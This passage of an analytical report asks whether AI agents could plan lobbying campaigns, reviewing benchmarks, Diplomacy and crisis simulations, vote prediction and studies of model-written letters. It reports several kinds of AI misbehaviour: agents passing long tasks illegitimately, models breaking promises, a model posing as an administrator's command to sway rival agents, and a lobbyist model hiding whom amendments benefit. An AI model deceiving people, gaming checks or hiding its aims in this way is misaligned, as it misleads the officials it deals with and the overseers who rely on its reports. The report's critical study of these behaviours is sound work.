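Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50 percent horizon (the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half), *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function that turned abilities into probabilities in Huang and colleagues' model. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

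A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These imply a *β* of about 0.8, which would put the 90 percent horizon at around nine minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates because it would need many more short tasks to estimate them. The gap was even wider in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 14.5 hours for 50 percent and about one hour for 80 percent. A lobbying firm that could tolerate one failure in five would therefore have to give a model much shorter tasks than the 50 percent horizon suggests.

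A model with a 50 percent success rate can also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

The 50 percent horizon has grown very quickly, as these rounded values from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, show:

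| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

GPT-5's value is higher here than in the forum thread because METR has since changed its tasks and analysis. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks, and the new estimates mostly fell within the uncertainty of the old ones. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 percent.

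The last row is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, says the set contains few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limit. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put the horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

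Some of the multiples in the table are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 was a smaller advance than it looks, and the gains since then have been more substantial.

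### How clean the tasks are

METR's older tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it assessed the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone. The people who set the task lengths had no background in the projects, so a 12-hour task would take a new hire 12 hours but might take an insider much less.

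Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the measure is too unrealistic for us to learn much from it. This seems too strong, because a model that can finish a well-specified 12-hour software task is clearly more capable than one that can only finish a four-minute task. But several of the differences that Witkin quotes from METR's original paper would matter a great deal in politics, because a campaign has rivals, a budget and deadlines. The tasks involved no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes.

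Carrying out a plan and scoring the result automatically is also an imperfect way to judge it, because an agent can sometimes pass the test without doing the work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate. METR says it checks for such cases and rescores them, so it isn't clear how much they inflate the published horizons.

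OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone completed research tasks that the company's own researchers needed done. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended on the type of work, ranging from 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users to 79 percent for monitoring training runs.

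These rates are lower than METR's chart suggests. By the curves for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete a three-hour task between two thirds and three quarters of the time, and OpenAI's agents in October were presumably stronger than a model from February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from similar data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Naam seems right about the present gap, though part of it may come from how people estimate task lengths, because METR timed newcomers while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows the work. The success rate also doubled in seven months, which suggests that agents are still improving on real tasks.

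None of these figures measures a time horizon for lobbying. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in negotiation, or of days in research for a briefing.

### Running a vending machine

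METR's tasks end when the agent submits its work, whereas a business or a campaign continues to be affected by its earlier decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a simulated vending machine business to test whether agents remain coherent over a long run. The agent orders stock, sets prices, keeps the machine filled and pays a daily fee. Each job is very simple, so a model that fails probably does so because it can't keep doing these jobs sensibly.

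In their experiments, the better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed, or fell into long loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. Memory limits did not seem to be the cause, because the failures were not clearly linked to when the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up. More plausibly, the agents were continuing the pattern of mistakes already in their record, which is how Sinha and colleagues later explained the errors of models without written reasoning on their adding task.

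These were models from early 2025, so their failures don't show how often a current agent would lose track of an order. The tests have also become harder. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces its own simulation, reports that Vending-Bench 2 extends the original to a simulated year and that a separate version has several agents compete, each with one machine. Other researchers have built simulations of a supermarket, a cross-border online shop, and up to four online stores that share a warehouse.

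Such simulations usually score an agent on how much money it has made, but *AutoVend* notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent may have set good prices but forgotten to reorder, or ordered badly but been lucky with demand. Some newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

Luck is a bigger problem when a plan can run only once. Suppose one lobbying plan would succeed 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. If two associations try one plan each, the worse plan succeeds while the better one fails in 16 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.4), and both plans have the same result in another 48 percent. A single trial of each therefore identifies the better plan in only 36 percent of cases. Researchers can repeat a simulation a hundred times, but its customers buy according to rules that its designers wrote. Similarly, an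 association that practised on simulated legislators would learn how to persuade them, but the same methods may not work on real legislators.

### When results can repair a plan

An agent that carries out its own plan can at least change the rest of it when something goes wrong. Suppose a vending agent prices a drink at $4 and sells none on the first day. It can try $3 the next day and $2.50 the day after, and within a week it may have a good price even though its original plan was poor. If sales figures arrived once a quarter, it could make only three changes before the year was over. The agent also has to be able to tell whether a change worked. If the weather turned hot on the day of the price cut, it couldn't tell whether the heat or the lower price had raised sales.

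In the travel experiments, feedback was sometimes fast but unclear. The TravelPlanner database covers 2022, and agents sometimes searched for the wrong dates. The search immediately returned nothing, which showed that something was wrong but not what, and the agent repeated the same dates until it gave up. Xie and colleagues found that invalid actions made up 37.3 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's errors in using the tools, and repetitive loops another 6 percent. Agents often repeated an action even after a message saying it was invalid, so unclear feedback doesn't fully explain these errors.

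Asking a model to check its own plan helps less than telling it what is wrong. Zheng and colleagues told models to check their finished itineraries and fix any mistakes, without saying whether there were any. Accuracy fell for every model, and fell further for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for the weaker GPT-3.5, perhaps because the stronger models were overconfident about their corrections. In Tantakoun and colleagues' study, by contrast, error messages that identified particular faults helped models repair most of their unreadable PDDL files.

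Software tasks give agents unusually useful feedback. A program that doesn't run usually produces an error message within seconds, and METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next problem. An agent can start with a mediocre plan and still finish. Feedback also helps in training. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Software horizons therefore describe how agents perform on the kind of work they have practised most, where mistakes are easiest to repair.

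Some steps in a lobbying campaign would give an agent similar help. A clerk who rejects a filing normally gives a reason, and the agent can correct the form and resubmit it before the deadline. But if the agent mistakes a committee member's politeness for a promise of support, it may not find out until the vote.

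## Planning when other people respond

A vague answer from a committee member is hard for an agent to interpret because the member decides what happens next. The definition of a valid plan assumes that each action has a known effect, but in lobbying most of the effects that matter are other people's decisions. A strategy can allow for refusals, but how well it works depends on how likely each response is.

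### Four people who must agree

Suppose the association's amendment needs the consent of four people in turn: a sponsor, the committee chair, a committee member with the deciding vote, and the leader who schedules votes in the full chamber. Each agrees with probability 0.7, whatever the others do. The chance that all four agree is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the plan fails about three times in four even though each step is likely to succeed.

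If the association has a second possible sponsor who would also agree with probability 0.7, its chance of getting a sponsor rises to 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. The whole plan then succeeds with probability 0.91 × 0.7³, or 0.31. But these figures are only as good as the estimate of 0.7:

| True chance that each person agrees | One candidate per step | Second sponsor | Second candidate at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
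| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

An error of 0.1 in the estimates changes the result more than the second sponsor does.

The estimates also help an association decide where to look for a second candidate. Adding one multiplies the plan's chance of success by 2 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of consent at that step, so it helps most where consent is least likely. Suppose the sponsor agrees with probability 0.9, the deciding member with 0.5 and the other two with 0.7 each. Finding an alternative to the deciding member raises the plan's chance from 0.22 to 0.33, while finding a second sponsor raises it only to 0.24. An association that confused the two estimates would look for a second sponsor.

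People's answers are rarely independent, either. If the first sponsor refuses because the amendment is unpopular, the second will probably refuse too. If the second would agree only 30 percent of the time after a refusal, the plan's chance of success falls from 0.31 to 0.27. In an extreme case, all four people follow their party's leadership, which supports the amendment with probability 0.7. Each person still agrees with probability 0.7, but the plan now succeeds 70 percent of the time, a second sponsor adds nothing, and the association should begin with the leadership.

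The calculation also assumes that the odds of each answer are fixed, but a committee chair may respond to what the association has just done or to a rival's better offer. Researchers have mostly used games, which have exact rules and a clear winner, to study planning that accounts for such responses.

### How Cicero planned

Programs can learn chess by playing against themselves. In balanced two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, some self-play methods are guaranteed to approach a strategy that nobody can beat on average. The guarantee no longer holds when players can also gain by cooperating, because a program that has only played with copies of itself may learn conventions that human allies don't share.

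Diplomacy is a game of this second kind. Seven players command the European powers on the eve of the First World War and try to capture supply centres on a map. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Players need allies because units can support one another's attacks, but the rules don't force anyone to keep a promise.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero, which Meta entered in an online league in 2022. Its language model wrote the messages but did not choose the moves. A separate planning module did that:

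1. It predicted what each of the other players would do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose the action with the best expected result for Cicero, given those predictions.
3. It gave the language model a set of intended moves for Cicero and the player it was addressing, and the language model wrote a message to fit them.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

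The module updated the intended moves whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

For the first step, the researchers used records of human games to train a model that imitated human players. Imitation alone was unreliable, so the planner assumed that people also want to do well. In simplified form, it gave each action *a* a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Here τ(*a*) is the imitation model's probability for the action, *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to the player, and λ determines how closely players stick to typical human behaviour. Suppose an ally has promised support, and the imitation model gives her an 80 percent chance of keeping the promise and a 20 percent chance of attacking. If attacking is worth one point more to her and λ is 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 40 percent. If λ is 0.5, the chance is 65 percent. The planner thus gives less weight to a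 promise when its maker would gain more by breaking it. An agent would need to treat a committee member's friendly words the same way.

In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero's planner predicted that England would withdraw its fleet from the Channel 85 percent of the time, and Cicero pulled back its own fleet. When England replied with hostility, the planner predicted an attack about 90 percent of the time, and Cicero attacked first. When England agreed only if France left two territories undefended, Cicero moved its fleet back but kept its armies in place.

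Cicero played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than once. The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. Cicero also considered only how a message would affect the current turn's actions, not how it would affect Cicero's relationship with a player over the rest of the game. A lobbyist who will need the same committee chair next year has to consider the longer relationship too.

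### Winning without persuading

Cicero's results don't show how much its messages helped. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero, with three copies in each game able to send messages and four unable to. Of the copies that could send messages, some could write freely, some could only discuss moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Copies sending the best kind of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random ones (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

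This may understate the value of talking to people, because copies of the same planner can already predict one another fairly well. But Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games with human players, and Cicero won nearly all of them, though it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the people. The players could reliably tell which opponent was Cicero. In the 2022 league nobody had identified it during a game, probably because nobody had told the players to look for a program.

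Cicero is therefore good evidence that a program can plan around other people's choices, but weaker evidence that it can change them. Its planner had a map, a list of legal moves and a way to estimate the value of every position. In a legislature, a planner would have only a partial list of legal moves and very little basis for estimating the value of a position.

### Diplomacy with general-purpose models

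Later researchers had ordinary language models play Diplomacy without a separate planner. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for each player. In each main test, one model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model.

The score combined years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, and larger models generally did better. But the top six models, down to Llama 3.3 70B at 38.1, had overlapping margins of error. Between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones.

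The models' main strategic weakness was ordering units to stay where they were. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to say, among other things, that nearly every such order wastes a turn. In a small test, Devstral-Small went from winning three games in ten to nine in ten. The gain was large for a few sentences, but the researchers had supplied the most important piece of strategy themselves.

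Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify promises in four models' messages and check whether their next orders kept them. The models broke between 35 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 percent (Kimi-K2) of their promises. They kept most promises to stay neutral and broke most promises to support someone's unit or join an attack. Duffy and colleagues see an emerging sense of strategic cost in this pattern. A simpler explanation for part of it could be that staying neutral is easy, whereas supporting another unit requires a correctly written order. The check counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it could not tell deliberate betrayal from incompetence.

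None of the opponents were people, so tactics that worked on them may not work on people. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey, which all the other players treated as an enemy, tried six ways of winning them over. The most effective was a message posing as an administrator's command to obey. It shifted allegiances more than twice as far as any apology, lie or argument, but would presumably not work on a committee chair.

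### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed recent evidence on how models forecast an opponent comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

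On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced its own intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full nuclear strike. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally a nuclear action became more severe by accident, and only the side that took it was told about the accident.

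The forecasts were often reasonable. Payne scored each action on a scale up to 1,000, but the models didn't see the scores. In games without a deadline, the average error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Major conventional operations score 80 and nuclear posturing 175, so even Claude's average error was nearly as large as the gap between them. It would also help to compare these errors with the error from assuming that the opponent would repeat its last action.

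Deadlines changed the results dramatically:

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and followed through, and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline, it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. On turn 11 of one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning. It wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's constraints on nuclear use, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in another game. It noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real attack, but then forecast another threat.

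In both games the model had noticed the danger but still expected the opponent to behave much as before. A political forecast could plausibly fail in the same way. A legislator who has opposed a bill all year may accept a compromise on the last night of the session, when the alternative is no bill at all. However, Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

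The simulation is less informative about whether models make concessions, because its rules offered little in return for them. The side that escalated further normally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, but the rules probably contributed to this, and to the use of tactical nuclear weapons by at least one side in 95 percent of games. In politics, by contrast, a small concession often wins over someone whose consent is still needed.

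### What a game leaves out

Results from these games are hard to apply to a legislature. The players know every possible action and exactly what counts as winning. They can't introduce a new issue, delay indefinitely or take the dispute to court. In Payne's crises, whatever one side gained the other lost, whereas a lobbyist can often offer a legislator something without the association giving up much.

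An automated political strategist would also have far less data to learn from. Cicero's researchers had 12.9 million messages from games, along with a record of what the players then did. Lobbyists and legislators mostly negotiate in private, and nobody keeps a comparable record.

Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in a simulation. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. An association that rehearsed its campaign against such models might prepare for the wrong reactions. *TradeWar* (2026), a simulation of trade negotiations between language models, describes its scope as bounded and non-predictive. That seems the right way to treat all of these results.

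### A legislature as a network

Another approach is to learn directly from political records. Sanders and Schneier (2021), in *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, described how a legislature might be represented as data for a machine-learning program. The paper is the fullest account of the kind of predictive model they later based their automated lobbying strategist on.

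They represent the legislature as a network. Each node is a person or institution, such as a senator, a lobbyist or a constituent, and each edge is a relation between two of them. Nodes have features such as party and seniority, while an edge might record how often two people communicate. With *n* nodes, *m* features per node and *p* features per edge, the nodes fill a table of *n* × *m* numbers and the edges an array of *n* × *n* × *p*. A program would train on many such networks with known outcomes, and could then make several kinds of prediction:

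| What the program predicts | Example |
|---|---|
| an outcome of the whole network | whether a bill will pass |
| a missing edge | whether two people are in contact although no record says so |
| a feature of a node | the position of a member who has not declared one |
| the importance of a feature | whether party predicts votes better than contact does |

Sanders and Schneier describe a second model that would treat politics as a sequence of events and predict the next event or the final result from what has happened so far. In one example, it estimates the chance that a sponsor will withdraw a bill if a particular lobbyist gets in touch before the first hearing. The model could in principle generate likely responses to each possible action, which would supply the branches of a strategy.

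Sanders and Schneier present all of this as a hypothesis and did not build or test either model. They knew of no dataset made for the purpose. They estimated that predicting features of nodes would typically require hundreds of nodes, and that predicting outcomes of whole networks would require thousands of networks. The United States has had 119 Congresses, so a program would have to treat each bill or committee as a separate network. Because many of those networks would contain the same people, a thousand of them would hold much less information than a thousand unrelated legislatures. They thought that people using AI for narrower tasks, such as analysing large numbers of documents, were a more realistic threat in the near term.

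### Predicting votes and events

Predicting how legislators will vote is the best-developed part of this programme, and it predates language models. A standard method uses past votes to place each legislator at a point *x* on a left-right line. The probability of a yes vote is then σ(*ax* − *b*), where *a* and *b* describe the bill and σ, as before, turns any number into a probability. For a bill with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, a legislator at 0.8 votes yes with probability 0.96, one at −0.8 with probability 0.04, and one at 0.1 with probability 0.60. The prediction is nearly certain for the first two but uncertain for the third, whose vote a lobbyist would most want to predict.

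Newer work uses language models to play the role of legislators. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) simulates a legislature to predict roll-call votes, in which each member's vote goes on record, and *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gives models the personas of the Parliament's members. A simulated member can react to the wording of a bill even when its subject has never come to a vote. But a model's training data may cover old votes, so the fairest test uses votes held after training.

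High accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose 96 of a chamber's 100 members always vote with their party and the other four are undecided on a bill. A program that predicted votes from party alone would be 96 percent accurate even if it were wrong about all four undecided members and about whether the bill passes.

Forecasts of political events have a similar problem. Researchers often score them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. If 3 percent of bills become law, a program that gives every bill a 3 percent chance will average about 0.03, which looks excellent even though its forecasts don't show which bills are more likely to pass. A useful test would compare a model with this simple rule and with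 experienced people, on bills whose outcome was uncertain.

Even a model that passed such a test would only have predicted what normally happens. A lobbyist needs to know how the result would differ if the association acted, but nobody can observe the same bill both with and without a phone call to its sponsor.

### Money, amendments and causes

Campaign contributions are the best-studied example of this difficulty. In *Buying Amendments?*, McKay (2019) argues that contributions are most likely to work when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting criticism. Small committee amendments fit this description well. Her study, which covers the 2009 health reform, was the main political evidence in the March 2023 essay on automated lobbyists. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, McKay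 used plagiarism-detection software, among other methods, to find wording that groups' written requests shared with senators' amendments. She also traced lobbyists' contributions, made personally or through political action committees (organisations that collect and distribute campaign money), to their clients and employers.

McKay found a significant relationship between contributions and legislative success, particularly for senators' amendments in committee. The relationship also appeared when she compared individual groups, whole sides of an issue, and pairs of one group and one senator. In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, a related study of the same legislation, McKay found that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as others to have their requests introduced as amendments.

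The matching text makes this stronger evidence than a correlation between money and votes. If a group asked for particular wording and a senator then proposed it, the request probably influenced the amendment. It is harder to tell whether the money had any influence, because lobbyists don't choose recipients at random. *What do campaign contributions buy?* reports that health lobbyists favoured legislators on the committees writing the Affordable Care Act, and were more likely to give to them during that work than at other times. They may also have favoured senators who already agreed with them.

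A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 senators are friendly to a group and would each propose its amendment 80 percent of the time, while 100 unfriendly senators would each propose it 20 percent of the time. Donations don't change these rates. The group donates to 75 of the friendly senators and 25 of the unfriendly ones.

| | Friendly senators | Unfriendly senators | Share who propose the amendment |
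|---|---|---|---|
| Received money | 75 | 25 | 65% |
| Received none | 25 | 75 | 35% |

A program trained on these records would correctly learn that senators who received money are much more likely to propose the amendment. If the group used the program to decide whom to pay, it would waste every dollar. Researchers can correct for legislators' friendliness if they can measure it, but private sympathies are difficult to measure. McKay is suitably cautious, concluding that legislative victories are "sometimes connected to campaign contributions".

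Sanders and Schneier suggest that someone could use the network model to test whether adding an edge, such as a working relationship between two people, would make an outcome more likely, and then encourage the two to collaborate. They overlook that legislators who worked together in the historical data often agreed beforehand, so introducing two who disagree may have no effect. The same problem applies to their example of the lobbyist who contacts a sponsor before a hearing. Past votes and contacts can help forecast what a legislator will do, but advice on how to change that behavior requires evidence about what causes it.

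The most direct way to get that evidence is an experiment that chooses at random which legislators to contact. Persuasion experiments on the public can recruit thousands of people, but Congress has only 535 voting members. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 60 percent, at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 770 legislators, split into two equal groups. The American state legislatures together have more than 7,000 members, so an experiment there could be large enough. But it would measure an average effect across many chambers, while the association's plan depends on one particular chair.

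## Bill analysis, letters and comments written by models

Much of the work in a lobbying campaign is reading and writing. Somebody has to notice a bill that affects the client, write to its sponsor and suggest different wording. Language models should be better suited to these steps than to deciding whom to approach and when.

### Which bills matter to a company

John Nay, a researcher at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, tested two such steps in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He did this in January 2023, two months before Sanders and Schneier published their essay on automated lobbyists, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released the previous November. He gave the model the title, subjects and official summary of a bill in the US Congress, along with a company's name and the business description from its annual report. The model had to decide whether the bill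 was at least somewhat relevant to the company, explain its answer, and state its confidence on a scale up to 100.

Nay had 485 pairs of bills and companies with known answers:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 75.1% |
| Always answering "not relevant" | 70.9% |
| text-davinci-002, the previous model | 52.2% |

The newer model, text-davinci-003, got about 20 more cases right than it would have by always answering no. Compared with that rule, each correct yes gains a case and each false alarm loses one, so the model's correct yeses outnumbered its false alarms by about 20. It was more useful than this lead suggests, because a lobbyist who always answers no will never find a relevant bill. But overall accuracy doesn't measure how many of the roughly 141 relevant bills the model missed. A company would probably accept several false alarms, each of which wastes a few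 minutes of someone's reading, to avoid missing one bill that threatened its main product.

Nay describes the model's confidence as relatively well calibrated, which seems generous. The model gave a confidence above 90 in 433 of the 485 cases and was right in 79 percent of them. The figures imply that it was right in only about 42 percent of the other 52, so its confidence was somewhat informative. A firm could have had a person check those 52 cases, but it should not have read a stated confidence of 95 as a 95 percent chance of being right.

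Nay expected accuracy to rise with better models and with more information, such as a bill's full text or a company's internal data. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the prediction was probably right. A model that can finish software tasks that take people hours should easily be able to match a bill's summary to a description of a business.

### A letter with the wrong aim

When the model judged a bill relevant, it also wrote to the bill's sponsor on the company's behalf. Nay prints the letters for Alkermes, which sells drugs for addiction and schizophrenia. They concern a bill that would have made Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate drug prices with manufacturers. Nay prompted the model to write a very persuasive letter that would get the sponsor to add provisions better for the company.

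The first letter was courteous and well organised, but it supported the price negotiations. It also supported a provision to license competing versions of a drug if negotiations failed, and included a request for further incentives for companies to negotiate. An Alkermes lawyer who signed it would have been lobbying for lower prices on the company's own products.

Nay then added a few sentences to the prompt, explaining that the company generally wanted fewer restrictions and higher profits and telling the model to justify its proposals on broader grounds. The second letter still praised the bill, but it asked Medicare to consider the cost of researching, manufacturing and marketing a drug when negotiating its price. Nay found this version more in line with what the company's lobbyist would want.

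The mistake resembles one in formal planning, where the goal is mistranslated and the planner returns a good plan for a different goal. The model identified the bill as relevant and wrote that negotiations "could potentially impact" the company's products, but not whether the impact would be good or bad. A current model would almost certainly infer that drug companies dislike price controls, but other interests are harder to infer from public documents. A company might support a strict safety rule because its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply, and it probably wouldn't say so in its annual report.

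This is also a single example, and Nay did not send the letters or have lobbyists rate them. He expected AI to take over a small part of lobbyists' daily work at first, leaving them more time for strategy, and he thought campaign donations were arguably more influential than anything a model could write. His larger worry was that the law, from which AI systems could learn human values, would become a less reliable guide to those values if AI had helped to shape it.

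A British service called Objector already sells people who oppose building projects near their homes something similar to Nay's two steps. According to *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, the service scans a planning application for grounds for objection and ranks them as high, medium or low impact. It then writes objection letters and speeches for the planning committee. The software doesn't have to work out what each customer wants, because they all want to object.

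### Amendments that hide whom they serve

Nay later joined a larger experiment on a task closer to the microlegislation that Sanders and Schneier described. In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) matched 936 bills in Congress with companies the bills might affect, which gave about 4,500 pairs. In each trial, one language model played a lobbyist and proposed an amendment that would secretly benefit one company. A second model played a critic and had to identify that company from a list of 4 to 12 that the bill might affect.

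The critics identified the right company from the first drafts between 43 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the model, when guessing would have succeeded between 8 and 25 percent of the time. After the lobbyist revised its text up to twice in response to the critic's comments, the rate was 13.8 to 42.4 percentage points lower. Larger models were better critics, but they also gained more from revision when they played the lobbyist.

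Some of this drop would have happened even if the lobbyist had learned nothing. A trial ended as soon as the critic picked the wrong company, so each revision could only lower the critic's identification rate. If a critic has an 80 percent chance of identifying the company in any draft, independently of the others, it will identify the company in all three drafts only 51 percent of the time (0.8³), a drop of 29 points. The critic's results on drafts of the same amendment are not independent, so the effect was probably smaller, but it still makes it hard to judge how much the lobbyist improved.

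Some differences between the game and a real legislature make hiding a benefit easier in the game, and others make it harder. A real lobbyist doesn't get an explanation from the reader who saw through the amendment. But a real legislator has no short list of suspects and may not suspect anything. The researchers also relied on another language model to judge whether each amendment would deliver the hidden benefit, and a company's lawyers would want a more reliable check.

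Dogra and colleagues also report that the lobbyist tended to be more successful with bills from states whose legislatures rank as less professional. This result is hard to interpret because the bills were all from Congress, and the reader in every trial was a language model, not a legislator from the state in question.

A 2026 conference paper found that language models are effective at microlegislation and called for more regulation of AI-powered lobbying. If models can produce amendments effectively, that would support the first part of Sanders and Schneier's sketch, the proposal writer, but it would not show that the amendments could pass.

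### 32,000 emails to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested model-written letters on real officials in 2020. They chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, education and health care. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on each, and GPT-3 produced its own versions after the researchers had given it the students' letters as examples. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, the researchers sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students had written half of them and GPT-3 the other half. (ChatGPT, despite the article's title, did not exist yet.)

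Legislators replied slightly less often to the emails written by GPT-3. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* gives the overall difference in reply rates as 2 percent, with no difference on three of the six issues. With about 16,000 emails of each kind, chance would rarely produce a gap of much more than one percentage point, so the difference was probably real. It has probably disappeared with newer models, since GPT-3 is now more than six years old.

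A reply is weak evidence of influence, however. Researchers use reply rates as a reasonable proxy for how responsive officials are to their constituents, but an office can thank someone for writing without anyone having considered the argument, and staff often have a standard answer ready for each common issue. The experiment makes this especially clear because its letters argued for opposite positions. A legislator who politely answered both a letter in favour of gun control and one against it could not have moved towards both positions.

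The students were also an undemanding comparison. GPT-3 nearly matched undergraduates at writing short emails that got an answer, but a trade association would compare a model with an experienced lobbyist who knows what the legislator has said about the issue. The experiment does show that a legislator's office could not be relied on to ignore machine-written mail, which was Kreps and Kriner's main concern.

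### Persuading the public and persuading officials

Experiments have directly measured how much conversations with language models change people's political views. In the largest, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more so. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual. The same methods also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

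That loss of accuracy would probably matter more in a legislator's office than in an online experiment. Officials hear from the other side and have staff who can check figures. A lobbyist who passes on a false claim may also lose the trust that got them the meeting.

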